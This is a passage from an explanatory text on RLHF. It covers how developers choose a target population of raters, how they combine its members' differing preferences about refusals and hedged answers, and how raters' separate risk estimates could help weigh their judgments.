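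This reply is right, but an explicit choice can still be a bad one. A developer could try several target populations and keep the one that gave the most convenient refusal rate. Committing to a target population before seeing the results would prevent this.

Developers who have chosen a population must still decide how to combine its members' preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a survey of the field, lists average utility, the utility of a subgroup, a personalized utility and a robust compromise as possible goals. These goals lead to different models in the earlier example with a hedged answer. With a refusal valued at 0 for everyone, the plain answer is worth +1 to group 1 and −2 to group 2, and the hedged answer is worth +1 and −0.5. Averaging the two groups equally favors the hedged answer. Protecting whichever group is worse off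 favors the refusal. A personalized model would refuse only the users who resemble group 2.

Part of the disagreement may be factual, though, and evidence can help settle that part. In the formula for a rater's choice, the weight on risk is multiplied by the amount of risk, so Carla might choose refusals because she cares more about a given danger than Ann does, or because she thinks the danger is four times as great. Comparisons can't distinguish these two reasons, but a developer could ask raters to estimate the risk separately and check their estimates against poisoning records. If Carla's estimates were more accurate than Ann's, the developer would have a reason, unrelated to her group's share of the population, to give her judgment more weight.
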